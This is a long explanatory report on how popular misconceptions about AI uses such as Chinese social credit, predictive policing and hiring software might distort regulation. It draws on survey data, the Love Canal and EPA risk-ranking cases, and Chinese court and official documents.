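# Popular misconceptions about AI systems in use, and their effect on what governments regulate

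## The popular accounts, and how a mistaken belief could change policy

Governments, police forces and employers use software to rate people, predict what they will do and sort their applications. Legislators in many countries have begun to regulate these uses, and Chinese social credit, predictive policing and automated hiring come up repeatedly as examples in the debate. Few people have direct knowledge of how these systems work. A system's popular account is the version of it that circulates in news, politics and conversation, whether or not it is accurate. Its documented record is what official papers, data, trials, audits, court filings and first-hand reporting show it does. Several writers on AI policy argue that a gap between the two does practical damage by distorting governance priorities, meaning how legislators, regulators and watchdogs direct their rules, money, staff and time.

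### Three popular accounts

According to the popular account, the Chinese state gives every citizen a single score based on data from cameras, payment apps and neighbours' reports. The score rises with charity work and falls with jaywalking or criticism of the Communist Party. A low score keeps people off trains and planes and out of good schools and jobs.

In the popular account, police software searches arrest records, social media and camera footage, predicts which individuals will commit crimes, and sends officers before anything has happened. People usually compare it to *Minority Report*, the 2002 film in which police arrest people before they commit murder.

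Large employers use applicant tracking systems (ATS) to store, search, sort and sometimes filter job applications. Job seekers tell each other that this software rejects most applicants before a person has read a word of their applications, and that a missing keyword or an unusual layout is enough to get a well-qualified applicant rejected.

### From belief to enforcement

A mistaken belief changes policy only if several steps happen in order. Members of the public come to believe something false about a system, and some of them want the government to act on it. Politicians put the issue ahead of others on the agenda. Someone drafts a rule whose wording fits the belief, and an agency then spends money and staff on enforcing the rule. If any step fails, the effect stops there, and each step needs its own kind of evidence.

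Showing that people hold a mistaken belief requires surveys with questions specific enough for an answer to be wrong ("does every citizen have a score?" rather than "does China worry you?") and a documented record to check the answers against. Heavy news coverage is not enough. Opinion polls on policy give some evidence, but not much, that the belief leads people to demand a law, because someone who holds the belief may favour the law for other reasons. A survey experiment, in which researchers show randomly chosen respondents different texts and compare their later answers, gives better evidence because researchers can change the belief and see whether support for the law changes too.

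If a mistaken belief affects which issues governments take up, the effect should be visible in hearings, bills and speeches. Attention should rise after the story spreads, and no other event should explain the rise equally well. The belief's effect on the wording of a rule is the easiest to check. A definition that fits the popular account but misses the documented practice is good evidence, and the evidence is stronger if drafts or debates mention the account by name. Effects on enforcement can be seen in budgets, inspections, cases and fines.

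Legislators and officials read the same news as everyone else, and one who believes the popular account can also write it into a bill without any public demand.

Even a complete chain would not prove misdirection, which is a shift of governance priorities away from larger or more tractable harms, caused by a mistaken belief. That definition includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise. A pointless ban that takes an afternoon to draft and costs nothing to keep on the books may displace nothing. Where something does give way, the error can take at least four forms:

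- A rule against something absent. Suppose a city forbids its libraries to use mind-reading cameras, which no library owns, and pays two inspectors to look for them.
- Neglect of something present. Suppose legislators think that landlords choose their tenants by hand, and so pass nothing on the screening software that most landlords use.
- The wrong cause. Suppose a bank's computer turns down everyone with less than two years at one address. The regulator orders an audit of the algorithm, and the two-year rule, which a manager wrote, stays in force.
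- The wrong remedy. Suppose an exam-marking program really does mark down pupils who use dialect spellings. The legislature takes secrecy to be the trouble and makes schools disclose the program. The pupils now know what marked them, and their marks are the same.

Rehak (2025) addresses the mistake about causes in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, arguing that talk of AI systems as agents that "act" or "decide" draws attention away from the companies and authorities that program, buy and deploy them.

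People can underestimate AI systems as well as overestimate them, and the same person may do both. For example, someone may think police software predicts crime far better than it does, yet not know that the local benefits office uses software at all. People who correct misconceptions tend to focus on exaggerations because those are more fun to correct, but the public won't demand regulation of a harm it hasn't heard of.

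### Vivid stories and the Love Canal case

The idea that vivid stories can distort regulation is older than the AI debate. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, by the economist Kuran and the legal scholar Sunstein (1999), starts from the availability heuristic, people's tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. It describes two social processes that build on this heuristic. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a risk adopt the view that others appear to hold. In a reputational cascade, people who have doubts keep quiet or go along because they would lose approval by dissenting. Each new expression of alarm makes examples easier to recall, so the danger seems more likely and more people express alarm.

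Kuran and Sunstein call the combined process an "availability cascade", and they call people who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs". These people may be activists, company representatives, journalists or officials, and many believe what they claim. Their campaigns can also do good by overcoming public apathy about a serious problem.

Their main case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside an old canal where the Hooker Chemical Company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 Lois Gibbs, a local resident, read frightening newspaper stories and organised petitions and protests. That August the state's health commissioner declared an emergency, and President Carter soon did the same. In May 1980 the *New York Times* gave front-page coverage to a leaked study reporting chromosomal abnormalities in eleven of thirty-six residents. The study had not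 been peer-reviewed, and scientists later discredited it. In polls of the period, eighty percent of Americans wanted prompt federal action on abandoned waste sites. Congress passed the Superfund clean-up law that year, with $1.6 billion for five years, and by 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion.

The case therefore covers every step from fear to spending. Kuran and Sunstein also explain why such a policy might outlast the evidence for it. Once everybody appears to agree, a doubter who speaks up becomes unpopular and changes nothing, so most doubters stay silent and the next generation learns the same account.

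But the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) was already drafting an ambitious waste law before the 1978 headlines, as Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge, so the publicity explains the law's passage better than its origin. Clapp (2009), in *The Love Canal Story Is Not Finished*, also traces the congressional hearings behind Superfund both to Love Canal and to similar cases around the country.

The belief may also have been less mistaken than it seemed in 1999, when Kuran and Sunstein wrote that scientists had found the alleged hazards "essentially unfounded". New York State researchers later published two studies of the former residents, covering 1979 to 1996. *Mortality among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg, Pantea and colleagues, 2008) could not show that overall death rates differed from those of the state or the county. But *Cancer Incidence among Former Love Canal Residents* (Gensburg,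 Pantea and colleagues, 2009) identified 304 cancer diagnoses among 5,052 people and reported raised ratios for some cancers. A raised ratio does not by itself tie a cancer to the landfill. Still, the question was open when Love Canal became the leading example of a false alarm, and anyone who calls a popular belief a myth risks treating an open question as settled.

### "Unfinished Business"

One neighbourhood is not enough evidence to tell whether public fear steers an agency in general. The EPA came closer to testing this when its administrator, Lee Thomas, had staff compare the risks of everything the agency might work on. The EPA published the comparison as *Unfinished Business* (1987).

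*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes the method. Morgenstern directed the agency's policy analysis office at the time. About 75 career managers and experts spent about nine months on 31 environmental problems, ranking them separately for cancer, other harm to health, ecological damage and "welfare" effects such as damage to materials. They did not try to combine the four rankings. They considered how much risk remained with existing controls in place. Where data were lacking, which was more often than they had hoped, they used their judgement.

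EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987) set these rankings beside polls that the Roper Organization had taken between 1984 and 1986. Some of the clearest mismatches, together with Morgenstern's description of where the agency put its effort, were these:

| Problem | Experts' ranking of the risk | Public concern, out of 15 problems | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites (in the polls, chemical waste disposal) | Medium to low | 1st | High |
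| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | 6th | Low |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health | 10th | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | 11th | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecology and welfare, low for health | 15th | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that the EPA's priorities were, overall, closer to public opinion than to estimated risk. The agency's Science Advisory Board pointed out the same pattern when it reviewed the study in *Reducing Risk* (1990). The board called the study a landmark but warned that its rankings rested on incomplete data and novel techniques.

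Morgenstern, who helped produce the figures, thought the mismatch in the table was "not necessarily inappropriate" rather than proof that ignorant voters had captured the agency. Some problems may have ranked low because the agency had spent years controlling them. He found that explanation more convincing for surface water than for waste sites, where the risk looked low without any such history. The study also left out the cost of reducing each risk, and without that nobody can say where the next dollar should be spent.

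The public may not have been mistaken at all. In the Roper polls, 76 percent called chemical waste disposal a "most serious" environmental problem, but only 16 percent thought toxic waste was near enough to their homes to threaten their own health. These answers do not suggest that people thought dumps were everywhere. EPA Journal suggests that experts and the public were answering somewhat different questions, since experts counted expected harm across the whole population, while the public also cared whether a risk was voluntary, familiar and fairly shared. Lack of knowledge is a more likely explanation for the public's view of global warming, a risk it underestimated.

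How public opinion affects priorities is uncertain too. Morgenstern himself attributes the EPA's priorities mainly to statutes. Congress had set the agency more detailed goals and deadlines than it could meet, and long-established programmes had employees and outside supporters to defend them. Public belief may still have mattered, because Congress wrote many of those laws in response to public concern. An agency can therefore keep acting on a decade-old fear because the law requires it to. Official attention may also have shaped what the public worried about, and a single round of polls cannot show which influenced the other.

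A claim that priorities are misdirected usually benefits someone. People who wanted every environmental protection to pass a cost-benefit test later used EPA's report as "a cudgel", according to a note on the website of Louisiana State University's law school.

### The argument about AI, and its rivals

*8 myths that are sabotaging modern AI governance*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026, is the plainest statement of the thesis for AI. Shafiabady, writing for herself and not for the Forum, argues that a small set of myths "misdirect regulatory attention" from systems that already affect hiring, credit and public benefits. In her account, organisations can disown the human choices behind AI if people think of it as mere code, rules don't cover software that ranks and sorts if people think AI only predicts, and regulators delay oversight if people think AI is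 a future problem. Each of these effects is plausible, but Shafiabady names no law that went wrong in this way and offers no data.

In *Recalibrating assumptions on AI*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Holland Michel (2023) draws on national AI strategies, bills and technical literature to argue that the wider the gap between a policy's assumption and the facts, the greater the risk that the policy does harm. One of his examples is close to the wording link of the chain. A national strategy proposed adding a requirement for AI-based solutions to the specifications of publicly financed investments, which he takes to mean that a project with AI would be chosen over one without. Enthusiasm influenced policy here, as fear did at Love Canal. Part of the paper's correction is now out of date, however. It described language models as capable of writing a passable high-school essay,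 but the models of 2026 are far more capable, and a regulator who still relied on that description would underestimate them.

Both texts deal mainly with ideas about AI in general. A narrower question is whether a false belief about a specific system has changed a specific law, and there are rival explanations for such a change in which factual beliefs hardly matter.

One possibility is that interest groups drive the change in policy. Kuran and Sunstein describe groups that supply members of Congress with information, testify at the hearings that follow and spread their message through leaks to journalists. Holland Michel himself says that the common assumptions about AI tend to serve "a narrow but powerful set of interests". If that is right, the false belief may be little more than a way for a lobby to present its case, and a lobby that can no longer use one story will find another. A second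 possibility is that a scandal changes policy without any false belief. An office wrongs thousands of people, the facts come out, and the legislature responds to an accurate story but leaves equal harms that caused no scandal for later.

The third rival is values, the subject of an old argument between Sunstein and his critics. In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue that rules about risk endorse one contested cultural vision over another. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that a real commitment to democracy forbids officials from simply dismissing popular perceptions as failures of reasoning. Sunstein (2006) replies in *Misfearing* that people do fear things that pose no significant danger and neglect things that do, and that the cultural differences largely result from the limits on human reasoning.

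The same law can look foolish on one of these views and sensible on another. A legislator who knows that no government at home scores its citizens may still vote to ban the practice because they believe the state must never do it. The EU's ban on social scoring could be an example. Correcting public misconceptions would help distinguish the explanations. If people learn what a system actually does, support based on a mistaken belief should fall, while support based on values should stay roughly the same. A law that a lobby wants will have its backers either way.

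## Surveys of what people know about AI in use

Researchers in Britain and the United States have repeatedly surveyed the public about AI. Most of their questions ask whether people have heard of a system and how they feel about it, and fewer test factual knowledge.

### Who has heard of what

The most useful British source is *How do people feel about AI?*, because it covers particular uses of AI rather than AI in general. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies how data and AI affect society, published it in March 2025 with the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI.

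The sample came from a standing panel that the National Centre for Social Research (NatCen) had recruited at random. NatCen invited 5,650 panel members in October and November 2024, and 3,513 took part, including 222 by telephone. An online-only poll would have missed people who don't use the internet. The institutes included extra people with low incomes, few digital skills, or Black or Asian backgrounds, then weighted the answers to match the UK population.

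Respondents read a definition of AI and then answered questions about eight uses of it. The results for six of them were:

| Use of AI | Had heard of it | Thought it beneficial | Were concerned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 93% | 45% | 75% |
| Facial recognition in policing | 90% | 91% | 39% |
| Large language models such as ChatGPT | 61% | 63% | 47% |
| Mental health chatbots | 25% | 36% | 63% |
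| Robotic care assistants | 24% | 55% | 58% |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 18% | 47% | 59% |

The other two uses were predicting whether someone will repay a loan, which 24 percent had heard of, and estimating cancer risk from a scan, which no more than half had heard of. On average, people thought the benefits of both outweighed their concerns.

People's awareness of a system had little to do with whether it was in use. Almost everybody had heard of driverless cars, which the institutes class among the technologies that are not yet part of everyday life, but most people had heard of neither AI welfare assessments nor AI loan assessments, which they class as already in use. The institutes attribute the difference to media coverage, which seems likely, although they did not measure coverage.

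People may still have a general suspicion that the state uses AI. In the UK government's regular tracking survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*, over half of adults thought public services already use it at least sometimes. Far fewer could have named welfare assessments as an example.

### Concern without awareness

The table shows no consistent relationship between awareness and concern. Nearly everybody had heard of driverless cars, which worried people most, and police facial recognition, which worried them least.

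Fifty-nine percent of respondents were concerned about the use of AI in welfare assessments, but only 18 percent had heard of it, so at least 41 percent were worried about something they first learned of from the questionnaire. Their concern may be sincere, but it could not have led them to ask for a law before the interview. If benefits software gets little political attention, these figures suggest that ignorance is a better explanation than indifference.

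Concern about welfare assessments had also risen, from 44 percent in the institutes' 2022/23 survey to 59 percent, although awareness of such tools had hardly changed. The institutes warn that the two samples differ, partly because the earlier one left out Northern Ireland. If the rise is real, more negative views of AI in general probably explain it better than news about benefits does, because concern rose for other uses too. The institutes report a rise for all six uses that appeared in both surveys, while NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports a rise for all but driverless cars.

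The institutes also compared individuals and found that, for six of the eight uses, people who had heard of the use were more likely to think its benefits outweighed their concerns. This held after the researchers allowed for age, income, education and general views of technology. The exceptions were police facial recognition and large language models. The finding does not show that information reassures people, because someone who has read about care robots, for example, may have liked the idea to begin with.

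Concern is not evidence of a false belief either. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, used the same survey to compare people with different political views. They scored each person from −3 to +3 by subtracting their level of concern from the benefit they saw. On welfare assessments, the most left-wing third of respondents averaged −0.6 and the most right-wing third +0.2. On police facial recognition, the most libertarian third averaged +0.7 and the most authoritarian third +1.6. Political outlook made almost no difference to scores on cancer scans.

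These links were fairly weak once Sippy and colleagues had controlled for income, age and other characteristics. But the gaps were widest where the state uses AI to identify suspects or decide who gets money, which suggests that people were partly giving their opinion of the police and the benefits system. This fits the argument that values, as well as factual mistakes, shape views about risk.

Demand for regulation is broad and unspecific. In the UK survey, 72 percent said that laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July of that year, 68 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Familiarity made only a modest difference: the figure was 71 percent among people who had not used AI in the past month and 63 percent among heavy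 users. A legislature could respond to this demand with almost any AI law, so a vivid story or a well-organised lobby could easily determine which one it passes.

### Questions with right answers

American researchers have come closer to testing for false beliefs. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research, a polling firm, asked 2,301 US adults multiple-choice questions about chatbots. Their analysis focused on attitudes, but they released the full data. Mishra (2026) used it in *How do people think AI works?* to examine who answered correctly.

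One question was about what a chatbot does when somebody asks it something:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned (counted as correct) | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| A person in the background writes each answer | 6% |

The public did barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing at random among four answers. But the choices were not random, since nearly half of respondents picked the same wrong answer. This suggests that those respondents think of the chatbot as a kind of search engine.

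They did much better on what chatbots are for, with 86 percent knowing that these programs write text and answer questions. Only 39 percent knew that the systems learn to write from huge amounts of existing text, while 33 percent thought that programmers had written rules for them. About half (51 percent) knew that a "hallucination" is something the system has made up. Another 21 percent thought it meant that the AI creates images in its mind.

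College graduates and frequent users were more likely to know how chatbots learn. The youngest adults did best on that question, and older people tended to choose the programmers' rules. But experience did not help with the question in the table, where only 27 percent of regular users chose the correct answer and 44 percent chose the database. On hallucinations, non-users did slightly better than users, 52 percent to 49. Mishra finds this difference surprising, but it may be due to chance, since the margin of error was 3.2 points for the whole sample and must be larger for each group.

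Some of the people who chose the database answer were partly right. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, and a user who has watched one do so could reasonably say that it looks things up. Mishra suspects that believing chatbots use a database makes people trust them too much. That is plausible, but his analysis doesn't compare how much people with and without this belief trust chatbots.

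People's confidence in their understanding of AI is also a poor guide to what they know. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* is based on a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults. Fifty-nine percent said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, respondents scored an average of 48 percent, about what random guessing would produce. Among daily users, 82 percent said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49 percent. The respondents came from an online pool and were not a random sample, so the exact national figures deserve some caution, but the gap between daily users' confidence and their scores is too large for that to matter much.

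These quizzes are mostly about AI in general or about chatbots, which people can try for themselves. If regular users misunderstand a program on their phones, people probably don't have an accurate picture of police or court databases in another country. But that is an inference, and it can't tell us what percentage of people are mistaken.

For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults in February 2026 what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. Respondents answered in their own words, and Pew sorted the replies into categories. Chatbots were the most common answer, at 29 percent. Another 8 percent named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, 7 percent named images and videos, and 6 percent named generative AI and large language models.

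Judging by the first associations people gave Pew, about one American in twelve gets their idea of AI from films. Someone who thinks first of ChatGPT may still think of *Minority Report* when the subject is AI in policing. Pew listed every category that made up at least 3 percent of replies, and none was software for hiring, policing or welfare.

Pew also asked how often people interact with AI. Thirty-six percent said at least several times a day, and 34 percent said less often than several times a week. People can report only the encounters they notice. A job applicant, for example, usually can't tell whether an employer's software has sorted their application.

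### Facial recognition, and what people think the law says

Surveys about police facial recognition show how much the results depend on the answer options. The Home Office, the British ministry in charge of policing, surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales in January 2025 for *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025). It found that 25 percent had heard "a lot" or "a fair amount" about police use of the technology, 41 percent had heard a little, 22 percent had heard of it but knew hardly anything, and 11 percent had never heard of it.

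Nearly nine in ten of the Home Office's respondents had at least heard of the technology, almost the same as the 90 percent awareness in the Ada Lovelace survey two months earlier. The public looks rather uninformed in the Home Office survey because it offered five answer options, while the Ada Lovelace survey offered two.

Other differences are harder to reconcile. In the Ada Lovelace survey, 66 percent picked greater accuracy than police officers as a benefit of facial recognition, but in the Home Office survey only 32 percent picked greater accuracy or reliability than officers. The Ada Lovelace question specified the task, identifying wanted criminals and missing persons, and the surveys listed different alternatives, which may account for much of the gap. In the Home Office survey, 20 percent chose possible bias as a concern, while in research for the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator,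 49 percent believed that the technology may work less well on some demographic groups. These figures may differ because people can hold that belief without choosing bias from a list of concerns.

People are also inconsistent when they report how much they have heard about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,240 people about this twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers was 0.56, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Some people had presumably heard more in the meantime, but the share who said they had heard at least a moderate amount went from 78 percent to 76 percent, so much of the change probably came from people answering a vague question differently the second time.

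In June 2025 the Policy Institute at King's College London and Liberty, a civil liberties organisation, surveyed over 2,000 UK adults for *Police use of facial recognition technology in the UK*. They asked people what they knew about the law and what they thought of the technology, and found "significant gaps in awareness" of how little regulation there was. Not knowing this may matter more for policy than misunderstanding how the cameras work, because people who think strict rules already exist have no reason to ask for them.

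How mistaken the respondents were depends on what counts as regulation. King's calls it "minimal", while POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, calls the laws that apply a "patchwork". Respondents who thought that some law governed the cameras were right, unless they had in mind an act of Parliament passed specifically for the cameras.

In the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the government announced new legal safeguards and an independent watchdog on 4 November. In its own survey, 64 percent of people supported police use of the technology and only 11 percent opposed it, so public alarm does not obviously explain the announcement. But supporters can also want rules. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Public attitudes to facial recognition technology* (2019), a survey of 4,109 UK adults, found support for government restrictions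 even though people knew little about the technology.

### Hiring, crime forecasting and social credit

None of these results measures belief in the popular accounts of hiring software, predictive policing or Chinese social credit. A question about facial recognition is a poor substitute for one about predictive policing, because facial recognition compares a face with stored pictures and does not forecast anything. Someone could understand it fully and still believe that police computers can predict murders.

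The Ada Lovelace Institute's 2022/23 survey covered 17 uses of AI, including the assessment of job applications, but split the questions between respondents, according to Modhvadia's slides *How do people feel about AI?*. For the second survey, the institutes wanted everyone to answer every question, so they cut the list to eight uses, dropping job applications, among others.

In 2026, Rutgers University researchers asked people what uses of AI in hiring they would accept, rather than what they knew about its use. Thirty-four percent would let AI assist with hiring decisions without making the final call, and fewer than one in ten would let it decide without human supervision. Twenty-six percent would let it assist with parole decisions. Seventy-six percent wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants. A person might want disclosure because they think software already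 rejects most applicants unread, or because they have no idea what employers do. To distinguish between these reasons, a survey would need to ask a factual question, such as how many applications out of a hundred a recruiter looks at.

The Ada Lovelace surveys provide even less evidence about social credit, because neither of their lists of uses includes it. They therefore don't show how many people in Western countries think that every Chinese citizen has a score, or even whether the belief is universal or rare.

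A good survey question about China's social credit system would be hard to write. In a multiple-choice question, some people will choose "a single national score" because it sounds familiar, and the detail in "court blacklists and local schemes" may give away the answer. An open question like Pew's avoids both problems, but the pollster then has to decide whether "they track everyone" counts as a belief in a score. Either kind of question would also need to allow for "don't know", because many people may never have thought about the matter before being asked.

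### Voters and legislators

These surveys sampled the general public. The UK has 650 members of parliament (MPs) and more than 50 million adults, so a random sample of 3,513 adults will usually include no MPs.

Legislators are more likely than most adults to have degrees, and graduates did better on some of the chatbot questions. In the Rutgers RAD Collaboratory's *Survey Highlights an Emerging Divide Over Artificial Intelligence in the U.S*, of nearly 4,800 people, those with more income and education also knew more about AI. Legislators might therefore be better informed than their voters. But they also spend their working days with campaigners, company representatives and journalists, some of whom have reasons to repeat a popular account, so they may hear it more often than anyone else.

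A legislator may also know the facts but repeat the popular account because voters recognise it. Speeches and bills don't show who believes the account, but an anonymous survey of legislators could.

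## Official documents and court data on China's social credit system

Official documents and court data do not support the popular belief that every Chinese citizen has a single score. Some cities have given residents points for everyday behaviour, but each scheme is local and most have few users. The bans on plane and train travel are real and affect millions of people, but courts impose them on people who have disobeyed a judgment, without using a score.

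### The parts of the system

"Social credit" is a label that the Chinese government puts on many separate programmes. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* (2022), by researchers at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, describes a "system of systems" in which 47 institutions have a hand. These are the main parts:

| Part | Who runs it | Whom it covers | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
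| Financial credit records | The central bank and credit reporting agencies | Borrowers | Helps lenders decide whom to lend to |
| Compliance files | Government agencies, which pool their records | Mainly companies | Gathers licences, penalties and violations under one identity number |
| Sector blacklists | Regulators of tax, food safety, wages and other fields | Serious offenders in each field | Sets off penalties from several agencies |
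| Judgment defaulter list | Courts | People and firms that have not obeyed a judgment | Publishes names, limits travel and spending |
| Local points schemes | Some cities | Mostly residents who sign up | Gives small rewards |

MERICS traces the social credit system to the early 1990s, when China was trying to build credit ratings for borrowers, many of them rural, who had no documented financial history. The idea of rating businesses more broadly dates from the late 1990s, when Premier Zhu Rongji asked a research team to find a remedy for fraud and broken contracts, according to *China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Schaefer, 2020), a study that the consultancy Trivium China wrote for a commission advising the US Congress. The team took the Chinese word for credit, *xinyong*, to mean something like trustworthiness, so repaying loans, keeping contracts and obeying regulations all counted.

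By 2020 at least 44 state agencies were contributing to the company files. Schaefer compares this to the US tax service, the FBI, the food regulator and every courthouse and police station sharing one platform. The files were mainly government records about compliance. She found no sign that they included facial recognition video, social media posts or online shopping histories.

Companies do have ratings, however, so it is wrong to answer the popular account by saying "there are no scores." In September 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, announced that it had rated 33 million domestic firms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Corporate Social Credit System*. The briefing also reports that the government's data include the number of Communist Party members a firm employs, and that firms with few members may be at a disadvantage.

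China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, and its central bank publish a catalogue of what the system may record. The latest edition, *全国公共信用信息基础目录（2025年版）* (2025), names about 40 blacklists and the body responsible for each. They include lists of serious tax offenders, employers who don't pay migrant workers, people who evade military service and firms that break food safety rules.

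A listing matters because of joint punishment, in which one agency blacklists a company and others penalize it too. A document issued with the catalogue allows 14 kinds of penalty. Government bodies can shut offenders out of an industry or a post, limit their spending, stop them leaving China and restrict their access to further education. They can also withhold subsidies and awards, or inspect a firm more often. Banks can choose to lend more cautiously.

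The catalogue sorts the permitted information into 13 categories, such as court records, penalties and professional qualifications. None covers friendships, shopping or camera footage. Two entries faintly resemble the popular account. Agencies may record awards to outstanding volunteers, and tax authorities keep personal credit points for people who work in tax services, so some Chinese citizens do have an official score tied to their occupation.

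### From an unpaid judgment to removal

The judgment defaulter list is the part of the system most likely to affect an ordinary person. The Supreme People's Court sets out the procedure in its 2017 rules on publishing defaulters' names (*最高人民法院关于公布失信被执行人名单信息的若干规定*).

Suppose a court orders a shop owner called Chen to pay a supplier 50,000 yuan (about $7,000), and she doesn't pay. The supplier asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court sends Chen a notice that must warn her about the blacklist. If she has the money and still refuses, the supplier can ask the court to list her, and the court has fifteen days to decide. The court can also list her on its own initiative.

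Chinese courts can put a debtor on the list of judgment defaulters on any of six grounds: refusing to pay despite being able to, obstructing enforcement by forgery or violence, evading it by hiding assets or staging lawsuits, failing to report property, breaching an order that limits spending, and breaking a settlement without good reason. Courts may not list children. They also may not list a debtor for refusing to pay if the debtor has offered enough security or if assets the court has already frozen would cover the debt.

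The president of the court signs a written decision that gives reasons and takes effect the same day. The court then publishes Chen's name, sex, age and identity number, what she owes, and what she did wrong. It sends the entry to government departments, banks and credit reporting agencies. If Chen worked for the state, the court would also inform her employer.

Chen can no longer buy plane tickets, high-speed rail tickets or luxury goods, according to Cao's *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (2026), a report in the state-owned newspaper China Daily. A court can impose spending limits before it lists someone, which is why breaching them is a ground for listing.

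If Chen pays, the court must delete her entry within three working days. The same deadline applies if she carries out a settlement, if the supplier asks for her removal and the court agrees, or if repeated searches after the court has closed the enforcement attempt find nothing to seize. If she had hidden assets, she would be on the list for two years, or up to five in serious cases. The court could then remove her early if she paid, but wouldn't have to. She can ask the court to correct a mistake and appeal to a higher court if it refuses, but the entry stays up during the appeal.

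The rules are enforced unevenly. Cao reports the case of a debtor named Gu, from Jiangsu province, who bought plane and high-speed rail tickets despite his restrictions and made 25 trips abroad, to places including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. His own account was frozen, so he linked his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat and made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court eventually convicted him, but the state would presumably have caught him sooner if it had been tracking every purchase.

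### How many people are on the list

The number of people on the list fell for the first time in 2024 and by another 5.2 percent in 2025, according to *最高人民法院工作报告* (2026), the Supreme People's Court's annual report to the national legislature. The report does not give the total number.

China's courts added 2.457 million entries to their blacklist in 2024, 23.4 percent fewer than the year before, and removed 2.821 million through credit repair, the procedure for clearing a record, according to court figures republished by 智通財經 (2025), a financial news service. In the first half of 2025 they added 1.033 million, down 2.46 percent, and about 1.12 million came off the list, according to GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025).

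In *China's social credit system is actually quite boring*, a September 2021 article on the MERICS website, Brussee estimated that 10 million people and companies were blacklisted and that about 75 percent of them, or roughly 7.5 million, were judgment defaulters. If the defaulter list was still about that size, the courts' figures for 2024 imply a net fall of around 5 percent.

The list may have shrunk partly because judges are listing fewer people who owe money, so the decline does not prove that more people are paying their debts. According to the court's report, judges do not list debtors who have nothing to seize and can give a grace period to those who are willing and likely to pay. In one of the report's examples, a food supplier in Anhui province avoided collapse and repaid nine million yuan after a court arranged a settlement. A court official quoted by Cao called the decline a "positive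 signal" that enforcement was working, which may also be true. Courts convicted 4,461 people in 2025 of refusing to carry out judgments.

### Where the single score came from

The idea that China has a single social credit score has real origins. In 2014 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to build a social credit system by 2020. According to MERICS, international coverage often gave the impression that one integrated system would launch in 2020, although the plan had never included an all-encompassing score. Chinese leaders did little to discourage this impression. Premier Li Keqiang promised the untrustworthy "restrictions with every step", and Schaefer notes the gap between such speeches and the system's legal limits.

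Much of the detail in the popular account probably comes from Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province where residents started with 1,000 points. Brussee describes volunteers there who watched their neighbours, and residents who lost points for quarrelling or not clearing snow from their porches. This comes close to the popular account, but it describes a single city.

MERICS says that the popularity of Sesame Credit "strongly contributed" to the belief that China has a unified nationwide score. Sesame Credit is a commercial rating from Alibaba, a technology group that runs payment and shopping platforms. Users can see their scores on their phones, and those with good ratings get preferential treatment. The government had discussed bringing technology companies into the official system but left them out because it feared side effects and a public backlash.

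Other cities set up points schemes, which MERICS compares to airline loyalty programmes. The only penalty users faced was losing access to small rewards. About 15 percent of people in Hangzhou had activated an account, 5 percent in Xiamen and 1.5 percent in Wuhu, and fewer used them regularly. Each city had its own criteria, and MERICS knew of only two pairs of cities that recognised each other's points.

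Some early plans were more ambitious. Suzhou wanted to work with gaming platforms to penalise people through its scheme, but did not do so. Weihai officials decided to leave jaywalking and red-light offences out of their scoring. The central government later banned punishments for low scores. Reports from 2018 that cities planned to score jaywalkers could therefore have been accurate, and part of the popular account is out of date rather than invented.

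### Spreadsheets, missing records and human decisions

The MERICS researchers collected 1,456 national and provincial documents issued between 2003 and 2020, and about 1,000 more from cities, to learn how the system worked. The documents repeatedly dealt with basic tasks, such as building databases and getting departments to share information, while big data and AI remained ambitions. Even in the 28 cities the central government had chosen as models, officials often relied on Excel sheets, and some published their data as images.

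These cities had blacklisted just over 700,000 people and companies, equal to about 0.5 percent of their combined population. Those who had defaulted on court judgments made up 70 to 90 percent of the listings.

The cities also inflated their results. According to Brussee, they claimed by mid-2020 to have collected 10 billion pieces of data, more than 70 per resident. MERICS found at most one or two per resident that related to credit. Officials have reason to exaggerate, since large numbers help them get promoted.

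Only 10 to 25 percent of the records on various sector blacklists reached the central social credit databases, and even the best databases were no more than 90 percent complete. MERICS took these figures from Schaefer's report, so the two sources are not independent. Because an agency can't punish someone for a listing it never receives, the figures undercut the official slogan that people who prove untrustworthy will face restrictions everywhere.

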